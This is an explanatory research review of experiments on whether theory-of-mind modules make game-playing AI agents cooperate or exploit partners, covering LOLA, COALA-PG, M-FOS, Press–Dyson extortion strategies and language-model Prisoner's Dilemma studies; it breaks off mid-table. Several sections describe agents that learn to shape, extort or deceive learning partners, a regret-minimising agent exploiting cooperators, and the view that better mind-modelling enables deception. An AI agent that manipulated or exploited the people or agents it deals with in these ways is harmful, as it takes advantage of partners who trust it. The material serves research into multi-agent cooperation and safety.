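# Do theory-of-mind modules make AI agents more cooperative or more exploitative? The experimental evidence

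## Theory-of-mind modules, the games used to test them, and what counts as exploitation

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to predict its behaviour from that. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 study of chimpanzees. Psychologists later applied it to children, and computer scientists have since tried to give artificial agents the same ability, often by adding an explicit component, called a theory-of-mind module, that models the other players in a game or joint task. Researchers can switch the module on or off and see how the agent's behaviour changes, including how it treats its partners.

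The classic test of theory of mind in people is the false-belief test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes a common version. A boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, his mother moves it to a green one. The child being tested is asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. To answer "the blue one", the child has to separate what Maxi believes from what the child knows to be true. In the original sample, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

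Theory of mind comes in orders, which count how many models are nested inside one another. A first-order agent models what its partner wants and will do next. A second-order agent also models how its partner models it, including what the partner expects it to do. This extra layer can change how an agent interprets an action. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game in which a donor either gives up 1 point so that someone else gets 3, or keeps everything. If Alice keeps everything, Bob has reason to think she is selfish. But if Bob kept everything in the previous round, Alice may only be responding in kind, and Bob can recognize this only by considering what she has come to believe about him. Each added order takes much more computation, because the number of nested models grows exponentially. Numbering also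 varies, and some authors speak of levels, where level zero is a model in which the other players do not react at all.

### Five kinds of module

Most agents in this literature are either reinforcement learners or language models. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to increase its total reward. A language-model agent reads a text description of the game and writes its move, usually with no further training while it plays. In most designs, the theory-of-mind module makes a prediction about another player, and a different part of the agent uses that prediction to choose an action.

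A neural network can be trained to predict what another agent will do. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes one built at DeepMind, called the ToMnet. Its character net compresses an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that represents the agent's general habits. Its mental state net does the same for the current episode. Its prediction net combines both with the current situation and outputs the probability of each next action, or of the agent ending up at a particular object. The ToMnet trains on many different agents in small grid worlds, so that it learns to predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from little evidence. It also learned to predict the behaviour of agents that held false beliefs about where things were. However, the ToMnet only observes, so it earns no payoff, and its predictions don't affect other agents unless someone connects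 them to an agent that acts.

Bayesian modules start from a list of things the partner might be trying to do and revise the probability of each as the partner moves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, applied this to a simulated kitchen in which two or three cooks prepare a dish without being able to talk. Each cook considers every possible allocation of cooks to sub-tasks (you chop the tomato while I fetch the plate, or we both deal with the tomato) and updates by Bayes' rule:

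P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ₜ P(actionsₜ | stateₜ, allocation)

The cook calculates the last factor from how useful each observed action would have been for the sub-task, with more useful actions making the sub-task more probable. A parameter β sets how rational the cook assumes the others are. At zero, the cook treats their moves as random, and at very high values it expects them always to choose the most useful action. This method is called inverse planning because it infers goals from actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use it to infer how much a partner cares about other people's payoffs.

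A different approach builds the prediction into the learning itself. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) starts from a naive learner, which improves its own return while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. If θ¹ and θ² are the parameters of the two policies and V¹ is the first agent's expected return, the naive learner adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). The paper's method, LOLA, adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the learning step the other agent is about to take to increase its own return. This adds one term to the update, which multiplies how much the partner's parameters affect the agent's return by how much the agent's parameters change the partner's next step. A LOLA agent can therefore choose its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns, which is known as opponent shaping.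 Basic LOLA needs direct access to the partner's parameters, which few real agents have, but the paper also gives a version that estimates them from observed play.

For language models, the module can be as small as an extra instruction. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had models play repeated games against each other and against simple strategies. They also introduced the technique of having the model predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. They call this social chain-of-thought, referred to here as predict-then-act prompting.

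*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most elaborate of the language-model designs. The model writes several guesses about another player's strategy in ordinary language, uses each to predict the player's next behaviour, and scores the guess on whether the prediction came true. The score V changes by 0.3 × (r − V), where r is 1 for a hit and −1 for a miss, and the agent treats a guess as reliable once its score reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at zero passes 0.7 after four hits in a row, and a single miss then lowers it to about 0.23. The agent uses the best guess to plan, and the model receives its highest-scoring guesses again when it writes new ones.

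### Ablation and self-play

To measure what a module contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or freeze that component, leave everything else alone and compare the results. The kitchen experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why the choice of comparison matters. With two cooks, the full Bayesian agents finished in 35.3 steps on average, while greedy agents, which ignore the others, needed 71.1. Most of this advantage remained when agents had the same planner and starting beliefs but never revised those beliefs in light of what the others did. These agents needed 37.6 steps, and their difference from the full agents was close to the measurement error. With three cooks, the gap between the full agents and those with fixed beliefs was clearer, at 34.5 steps against 41.3.

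These figures come from self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. Self-play is convenient, and in a joint task it shows whether an agent can work with copies of itself. It is a poor test for exploitation, because when both players have the same module in a symmetric game, their average payoffs are equal by construction and neither can do well at the other's expense in the long run. Exploitation requires a different kind of partner. The easiest to exploit is a naive partner, which neither models the agent nor retaliates, for example because it always cooperates or because it learns as if the agent were part of the environment.

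### The games

The most common test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) used the payoffs below for pairs of language models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
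| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate (3 each) than if they both defect (1 each). Games with this structure are called social dilemmas.

Suppose an agent's module estimates that its partner will cooperate with probability p, and the two play once. Defecting earns an expected 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and cooperating earns 3p. The advantage of defecting is therefore 1 + p, which is 1.1 points against a partner who will probably defect (p = 0.1) and 1.9 against one who will probably cooperate (p = 0.9). A selfish agent thus expects to gain more from defecting when it is more confident that its partner will cooperate. Defecting lowers the partner's expected payoff by 4 − p, or 3.1 points when p = 0.9.

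A purely selfish agent defects here at every value of p, so the prediction doesn't change its choice. The prediction starts to matter once something weighs against defection. For example, if the agent's designers subtract a fixed 1.5 points from its reward whenever it defects, it will defect only when p is above one half, meaning against partners it expects to cooperate. This is because defecting gains more points against a partner who cooperates than against one who defects.

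When a game is repeated, a partner can retaliate. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, an agent that always defects earns 14 points (5 once and 1 nine times), while one that always cooperates earns 30. Against a partner who cooperates no matter what, the same two strategies earn 50 and 30. A selfish agent that can tell these partners apart will cooperate with tit-for-tat and exploit the unconditional cooperator, with no change to its module or its goals. An agent that knows which round is the last can also defect there safely and score 32 points against tit-for-tat. If both players reason this way, cooperation unravels backwards from the final round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fixed the length at 15 rounds but did not tell the players, which makes conditional cooperation a reasonable policy even for selfish ones.

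In a coordination game, the players gain by matching their choices, even if they would rather match on different things. The usual example is the Battle of the Sexes, which textbooks now often call Bach or Stravinsky. Payoffs vary between experiments, but 2, 1 and 0 are enough to show the structure.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

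In this game, a good prediction tends to help both players. If the agent is 90% sure that its partner will pick B, choosing B earns the agent 0.9 points on average and the partner 1.8, while choosing A earns them 0.2 and 0.1. Their interests conflict only when the agent is unsure. If q is the probability that the partner picks A, the agent does better by choosing A when q is above one third, but that choice is better for the partner only when q is above two thirds. Over many rounds, players who take turns average 1.5 points each, but an agent that has worked out that its partner will always yield can insist on A every time and get 2 points a round while the partner gets 1.

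In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to split a sum, say 10 points, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept any positive amount, but the proposer may face one who refuses low offers, and so gains from knowing the lowest offer that responder will accept. Researchers also test modules in more complex negotiations and in hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest.

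### Cooperation, exploitation and the agent's own score

This report judges a module's effect on cooperation by payoffs, rather than by the move called "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the word means the same thing across games. A module makes an agent more cooperative when both players earn more than they would if the same agent lacked the module. It makes the agent exploitative when the agent's payoff rises and the partner's falls. The table applies these definitions to some possible changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with the agent's payoff first.

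| Without the module | With the module | Agent | Partner | Sum of both | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | +2 | +2 | +4 | Cooperation |
| 3, 3 | 5, 0 | +2 | −3 | −1 | Exploitation |
| 1, 1 | 5, 0 | +4 | −1 | +3 | Exploitation |
| 0, 5 | 1, 1 | +1 | −4 | −3 | Exploitation by the definition |

The agent gains 2 points when mutual defection gives way to mutual cooperation, and also gains 2 when it starts defecting against a cooperative partner. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they record only the agent's own reward. The sum of rewards, which Foerster and colleagues mention as one measure of social welfare, is not a safe substitute either, because it rises by 3 when an agent in mutual defection gets its partner to cooperate while continuing to defect itself.

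The definition does not fit every case well. In the last row, the agent has only stopped letting itself be cheated, which most people would call self-defence. In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so any successful module would count as exploitative and the label would be uninformative. The label is useful mainly where both players could have gained. It also depends on how the agent played before. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who learns that his responder accepts 3 points or more will offer 3 and keep 7. He has exploited her if he used to offer 5, but he has made them both better off if he used to offer 1 and she used to refuse.

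### Predicting well and acting on the prediction

A module can also fail to affect behaviour at all, because an agent may predict its partner correctly and then ignore the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models, separate the two abilities and give each a measure. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others do. Let a₁, …, a_T be the other agent's actions over T steps and â₁, …, â_T the predicted ones. The literal loss is

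D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

where φ picks out the aspect of behaviour that matters (the raw moves, or a goal or belief behind them) and D is a measure of distance. In their own experiments D is just the percentage of moves predicted wrongly.

Functional theory of mind is how well the agent's own actions fit the partner it actually faces. Its measure is regret, the reward lost against the best possible reply to that partner:

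Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

where rₜ is the reward the agent received at step t and rₜ* the reward the best reply would have brought. The two measures can come apart completely. Imagine 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, against a player who always plays rock. A model that predicts rock every time has a literal loss of zero. If it nevertheless spreads its own moves evenly over the three options, it averages nothing where paper would have earned 100, a regret of one point per round, and several open-source language models came close to this in the paper's tests. Riemer and colleagues also compute the regret of an imaginary player that trusts the model's predictions and replies to them rationally. When that figure is low and the real regret is high, the fault lies in the use of the prediction.

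They add that functional theory of mind does not require an explicit module, since a learner can arrive at a well-adapted policy without representing its partner. If an ablation shows no effect, the rest of the agent may therefore already do what the module does. Definitions of "functional" also vary. Pechon-Elkins and Chun say an agent has functional theory of mind if its behaviour is consistent with holding, updating and using models of others, and they do not compare that behaviour to a best reply.

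Regret does not take the partner's welfare into account. Against someone who always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that also cooperates incurs 2 points of regret per round, because it gets 3 points when it could have had 5. To have zero regret, it would have to defect in every round. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, constant defection produces 18 points of regret and constant cooperation only 2. Riemer and colleagues accept the implication. They say people will probably welcome this kind of adaptation from an agent that works with them and resent it from one that works against them, and they want guardrails for the second situation.

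### Three views

Researchers disagree about which of these effects to expect from a theory-of-mind module.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues defend the cooperation view, that understanding others lets agents find trustworthy partners and sustain cooperation where simpler strategies fail. They support it with an agent that also values the payoffs of partners it believes to be like itself.

On the exploitation view, the better an agent models other minds, the better it can deceive and take advantage of them. Hieu Minh Nguyen sets out a version of this view for language models in *ToM4AI 2025*, the workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

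On the reward view, the module only makes an agent more effective at whatever earns it reward. The same module would therefore lead to cooperation if the reward is prosocial, meaning that it also includes the partner's payoff or fairness, and to exploitation if the reward is selfish and the partner cannot retaliate.

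## The view that modelling others makes agents cooperate

An agent that predicts only its partner's next move has no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Supporters of the cooperation view have in mind an agent that also predicts how its partner will respond to each of its own moves. Such an agent can see how much defecting now will reduce its payoff in later rounds, and will often find that cooperating earns more. It does not have to care about its partner, and Foerster and colleagues describe their agents as learning to cooperate "out of self-interest".

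### Why cooperation pays against tit-for-tat

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent values a point one round ahead at δ, a point two rounds ahead at δ², and so on, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. This factor can also stand for the probability of another round.

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the agent's last move, so the agent's partner is always about to either cooperate or defect. A best plan can respond to each of these two situations the same way every time, which leaves three plans to compare.

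| Plan | Agent's payoffs | Discounted total | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − δ) | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 6.5 | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − δ²) | 7.8 | 26.3 |

Cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation is harder to beat, because the partner resumes cooperating after each defection and the agent can then defect again. Cooperation does at least as well as alternating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Cooperation is therefore the best plan only when δ is at least 2/3. The agent does best by alternating when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and by always defecting when δ is below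 1/4.

The agent still has to distinguish a reciprocating partner from one that cooperates unconditionally, and the calculation depends on the partner already reciprocating. When two agents both learn from scratch, neither starts with such a partner, so supporters of the view have to explain how reciprocity begins.

### Adding the partner's learning step

LOLA was an early answer to this problem. Two naive learners usually end up defecting, whereas a LOLA agent takes into account the naive learning step that it expects from its partner. With step size η, that step is

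Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's parameters. The step depends on θ¹, because the agent's policy determines which changes would benefit the partner. If the step is small, the agent's return afterwards is approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The agent differentiates this with respect to its own parameters, letting Δθ² vary with θ¹. (For simplicity, the method ignores the fact that ∇₂V¹ in the last term also varies with θ¹.) With its own step size α, the agent's update is

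Δθ¹ = α ∇₁V¹ + αη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is the naive learner's entire update. LOLA adds the second term, in which ∇₂V¹ represents the partner's effect on the agent's return and ∇₁∇₂V² represents the agent's effect on the partner's next step.

If the agent cooperates more often after its partner has cooperated, cooperation becomes more rewarding for the partner. The partner's next learning step then moves towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. The second term therefore favours reciprocity even when the first favours defection, but only if the agents remember the previous round. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a player who defects alone, which leaves the other with −3. With these payoffs, a player gains exactly 1 by defecting in a single round, whatever the other does. Without memory, nothing in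 the agent's policy could change the partner's incentive, so the second term would be zero.

In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to constant cooperation, and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, naive learners averaged −1.98 and LOLA agents −1.17. A LOLA agent without the second term is a naive learner, so the comparison shows the effect of adding that term, and both players do better with it. A further level of modelling did not help. When one of two LOLA agents switched to a version that assumes its partner also uses LOLA, its return fell from −1.04 to −1.17 and its partner's fell from −1.04 to −1.14.

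LOLA agents cooperated less when they had to infer their partner's policy. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, while LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked their own colour about 80% of the time. LOLA agents that had to estimate their partner's policy from its observed moves did so about 60% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore depended on access to the partner's parameters, which agents rarely have.

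Cooperation between two LOLA agents is also odd, since each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022), a follow-up paper by Timon Willi and colleagues, calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why LOLA worked anyway. They varied how many learning steps ahead a LOLA agent simulates. With only a few steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is itself trying to shape the agent, and the agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated partner drifts away from the real one and gives in to pressure. Each agent then demands unequal terms that the other never accepts, so they cooperate less and both earn little. Meulemans and colleagues improved the result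 by adding back the ordinary gradient against the partner's current policy.

### Cooperation among agents that watch or infer

Their own method, COALA-PG, does not need the partner's parameters. The agent plays a long series of games against a partner that updates its policy between games. It keeps the whole series in memory and learns from its total reward, so it can discover by trial and error how its behaviour in one game changes the partner's play in later ones. The partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, so any single move shifts its policy by only about 1/B. COALA-PG compensates by crediting each move with the average later return across all B games and summing these contributions over the batch instead of averaging them.

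Meulemans and colleagues first tested learning-aware agents with simple policies and exact returns, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Across 32 random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate in groups that also contained naive learners, but kept defecting in groups made up only of learning-aware agents.

The explanation is that learning-aware agents can lead naive learners into cooperating, usually on terms that favour the learning-aware agents, so they have a reason to move away from mutual defection. When two learning-aware agents meet, neither accepts unequal terms, and their attempts to shape each other push both towards full cooperation. Without naive learners in the group, no agent sees its partners learn, so none finds out how its defections affect what partners do later.

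The pattern held for neural-network agents, which had to work out what kind of partner they faced. It also held in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone has cleaned a nearby river. Each player would rather leave the cleaning to the other, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a few steps. Compared with agents trained by earlier methods, COALA-PG agents from mixed groups earned more with each other, divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less. These neural-network results come from five seeds per condition. The learning rule also mattered. With the same network and mix of partners, an older rule called M-FOS led the whole group to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

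Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the division into naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents used in-context learning, adapting to a partner within a single game by reading the game's history, without changing the network's parameters. Each game lasted 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues. Half the time, a learning agent played another learning agent. The other half, it played a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

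One of their two learning methods comes close to a theory-of-mind module. A network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the partner's moves and the rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds following each possible action, and it then chooses action a with probability

π(a | history) ∝ p(a | history) × exp(β Q(history, a))

where p is the network's own prediction of what the agent will do, Q is the average simulated return and β sets how strongly that return counts. The other method, a standard one called A2C, learns which actions pay without explicitly predicting the partner.

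Across ten seeds, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learning agents. Both ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, and also when they told the agents at the start of each game whom they were facing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. The second result is a problem for a simple version of the cooperation view, because agents with perfect information about their partner's identity failed to cooperate. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that has to infer its partner's strategy learns to adapt during the game, which lets its partner influence it. When both agents can be influenced, each can reward the other for cooperating. An agent that knows its partner in advance has less need to adapt, so its partner gains less from rewarding it.

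The first ablation changed more than one thing, because for the predicting agents Weis and colleagues also replaced the initial training games with random sequences of moves. In a separate experiment, pairs of A2C agents that had already learned to take advantage of adaptive partners first moved towards cooperation, but some then fell back into defection, depending on the seed. Since A2C agents cooperated too, cooperation does not seem to require an explicit predictor.

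In both papers, every agent maximized only its own payoff, so cooperation in these games does not require a prosocial reward. But the designers chose whom the agents trained with, and that choice determined whether they cooperated or defected.

### A proof that agents reach equilibrium

Experiments like these leave open whether agents that model each other must end up cooperating. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a general result about agents with two abilities he regards as basic to theory of mind. A "reasonably reasoning" agent updates its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule, and its plan for the rest of the game eventually approaches the best reply to those beliefs, at least in the situations that actually arise.

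The proof covers games that repeat forever, with a finite set of actions and moves that everyone can see. It excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, that have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a definite action. It also assumes that each agent's initial beliefs do not rule out anything that can actually happen. Given this assumption, an established theorem implies that the agent's forecasts of future play become accurate as evidence accumulates. If every player forecasts accurately and replies almost optimally, no one can gain much by changing strategy, which is roughly the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Kang shows that, with probability 1, play eventually gets and stays arbitrarily close to some approximate equilibrium of the remaining game, but he sets no limit on how long this takes.

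Language models do not calculate exact best replies, so Kang also analyses an agent that samples one guess about its partner's strategy from its current beliefs and plays the best reply to that guess. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent samples would differ. An agent that assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another has an expected loss of at most 0.18, and the loss shrinks as the evidence increasingly favours the right strategy. This version requires the agent to consider the partner's true strategy possible from the start.

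The equilibrium need not be cooperative. Two players who always defect, each expecting the other to do the same, are in equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at every δ. Two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium when δ is high enough, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Kang proves that agents that predict only the next move and reply to it, as in predict-then-act prompting, converge to an equilibrium of the single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

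His experiments fit this reading. Two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B played 200 rounds, and each further round followed with probability 0.75. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got −5. By the earlier method, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is best in this game once δ reaches 2/5, so future rounds were likely enough to support cooperation. In rounds 190 to 200, play matched an equilibrium in every run with every method, but mutual defection also counts as a success by this measure.

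Kang then described a cooperative strategy in the prompt, with three rounds of punishment for a defection and then forgiveness, and told the agents to expect their partner to follow it. Agents that guessed the partner's strategy and simulated the consequences of their own cooperated as described in 99.5% of the final rounds. Agents that chose directly, or predicted only the next move, never did. When the agents also had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards, the figures were 72.7% for agents that simulated, 15% for those that predicted the next move and 0% for those that chose directly. Planning over the rest of the game thus let the agents keep to a cooperative strategy, but Kang had supplied both the strategy and the expectation that the partner would follow it.

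### Forgiving partners and shared interests

The argument from tit-for-tat depends on a partner who punishes reliably. Suppose instead that the partner forgives each defection with probability g, cooperating on the next move. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating now expects 5 and then 3g, so steady cooperation is at least as good only if δ ≥ 2/(3(1 − g)). When g reaches 1/3, this would require δ = 1, so with any discounting, some cheating pays. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1/2, an alternating agent totals 33.4 and its partner 18.9, whereas steady cooperation would give them 30 each. A more accurate model of this partner therefore leads a selfish agent to exploit it, by the same reasoning that favoured cooperation with tit-for-tat.

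The evidence also comes from long interactions. Foerster and colleagues set δ at 0.96 because cooperation is known to need a long horizon. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, which they say is enough for networks as small as theirs. None of these experiments tests whether modelling a partner produces cooperation when the players meet only a few times.

Some studies that report more cooperation involve no temptation to cheat. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built agents that use active inference, which means they choose actions both to reach outcomes they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. An agent with a theory-of-mind module keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what its partner believes, and it predicts what the partner will probably do before evaluating its own options.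 They gave the module to one of two agents on a three-by-three grid and compared that pair with a pair in which neither agent had it.

In one task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places. Without the module, both took the shortest route through the centre, collided and got stuck. The agent with the module predicted that its partner would cross the centre, and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of one apple, and more might have grown elsewhere. Without the module, both headed for the known apple and only one could eat it. With the module, one agent left that apple to its partner and found another, so both ate.

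Both agents gained in each task, so this counts as cooperation by the definition used here, even though neither agent preferred to help the other. But the results are illustrative runs without statistics, and the agent with the module already knew its partner's goals. Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only broadly compatible goals, and leave direct conflicts to future work. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can earn more by making its partner worse off, but here the agent with the module had nothing to gain from getting in its partner's way, since a collision would have left it stuck too and a contested apple might have gone to the other agent.

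## The view that modelling others makes agents exploit their partners

The same calculation leads a selfish agent to cooperate with tit-for-tat and to defect against a partner who never retaliates. Defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns the agent 5 points a round instead of 3, without lowering its later scores.

A module can therefore turn a cooperative agent into an exploitative one. Suppose a share u of possible partners cooperate unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat. Games last ten rounds, and the agent either always cooperates or always defects. If it cannot tell partners apart, it expects 30 points from cooperating and 50u + 14(1 − u) from defecting, so it cooperates with everyone as long as u is below 4/9. With a module that identifies each partner's strategy from the start, the agent still cooperates with tit-for-tat players but defects against unconditional cooperators.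 It then earns 20 more points against each unconditional cooperator, who earns 30 fewer.

When u is above 4/9, the same module instead makes the agent more cooperative. The agent would otherwise defect against everyone, but with the module it cooperates with tit-for-tat players, which earns it 16 more points and them 21 more. In this example, the module leads to new exploitation only where reciprocators are common enough that the agent would have cooperated without it.

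Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit, though, and most learning agents change their behaviour when it stops earning them reward. The exploitation view is more worrying if a well-informed agent can take advantage of learning agents too.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can do this with a fixed strategy. The strategy forces a linear relation between the long-run average scores of the two players, X and Y, whatever Y does:

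s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

Here 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ = 3, X earns three points above 1 for every point Y earns above 1.

X only needs to remember the previous round. One strategy that enforces χ = 3 is the following.

| Previous round | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 11/13 |
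| Only Y defected | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only X defected | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the middle one. If X has just cooperated, she lowers her probability of cooperating from 1 by 1/26 for each point the middle column is below zero. If she has just defected, she raises it from 0 by 1/26 for each point the middle column is above zero. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The middle column must therefore average zero too, which is the equation above. Press and Dyson prove the result using a determinant that equals zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies.

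If Y always cooperates, X defects in 4 of every 11 rounds, and the average scores are 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y. If Y always defects, both average 1. Y therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though X takes three quarters of the gain over mutual defection. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, Y started by always defecting and changed his strategy in small steps to raise his own score. In all ten plotted runs, Y ended up cooperating fully, with average scores of 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y.

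This is exploitation relative to mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points. But both players earn more than they would from mutual defection, so by the payoff definition an extortioner can make a pair of defectors more cooperative.

In Press and Dyson's analysis, X needs no model of Y while she plays, but theory of mind matters more for Y. If he believes that X might change her strategy in response to his, he can refuse to cooperate until she lowers her demand. With χ = 3, he loses 0.91 points a round by refusing completely, and she loses 2.73. The game is then an ultimatum game, and X benefits from knowing whether Y will refuse. If she cannot change her strategy, refusing lowers his score without any later gain.

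Experiments with people fit this account fairly well. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players did, because people refused to cooperate fully even when this reduced their own earnings. However, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking when games were long enough and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate strategies then ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives. People may have seen less point in punishing a program they did not expect to change its behaviour.

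### Shaping a partner over a whole learning run

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, M-FOS, that learns by trial and error how to exploit partners that are also learning, whereas an extortioner has to know the right strategy in advance. M-FOS treats the partner's entire learning run as one long game. On each move, it chooses a policy, and its payoff is what that policy earns in a full repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner then takes a learning step before M-FOS chooses again.

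In the notation used earlier for LOLA, M-FOS tries to maximize

Σₜ V¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ), where θ²ₜ₊₁ = θ²ₜ + η ∇₂V²(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

when its partner is a naive learner. It chooses each θ¹ₜ₊₁ after seeing both players' previous policies. LOLA looks one learning step ahead, whereas M-FOS learns from its total return over 100 steps. It can therefore accept a poor return early in the run if this makes the partner more profitable later. It does not need to know the partner's learning rule, because it practises on many complete runs.

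Against a naive learner, M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperative enough. It then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The partner kept adjusting, but its learning steps were too small to reach its best reply before M-FOS changed policy again.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and separately with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variants. They tested it against naive learners, LOLA agents and M-MAML agents, which learn a good starting policy by anticipating both players' later learning steps. The table gives average payoffs per round, first for the agent in the column heading and then for its partner. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect.

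| Partner | Naive learner | M-FOS, PPO | M-FOS, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98, −1.98 | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.52, −1.30 | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −1.28, −1.25 | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

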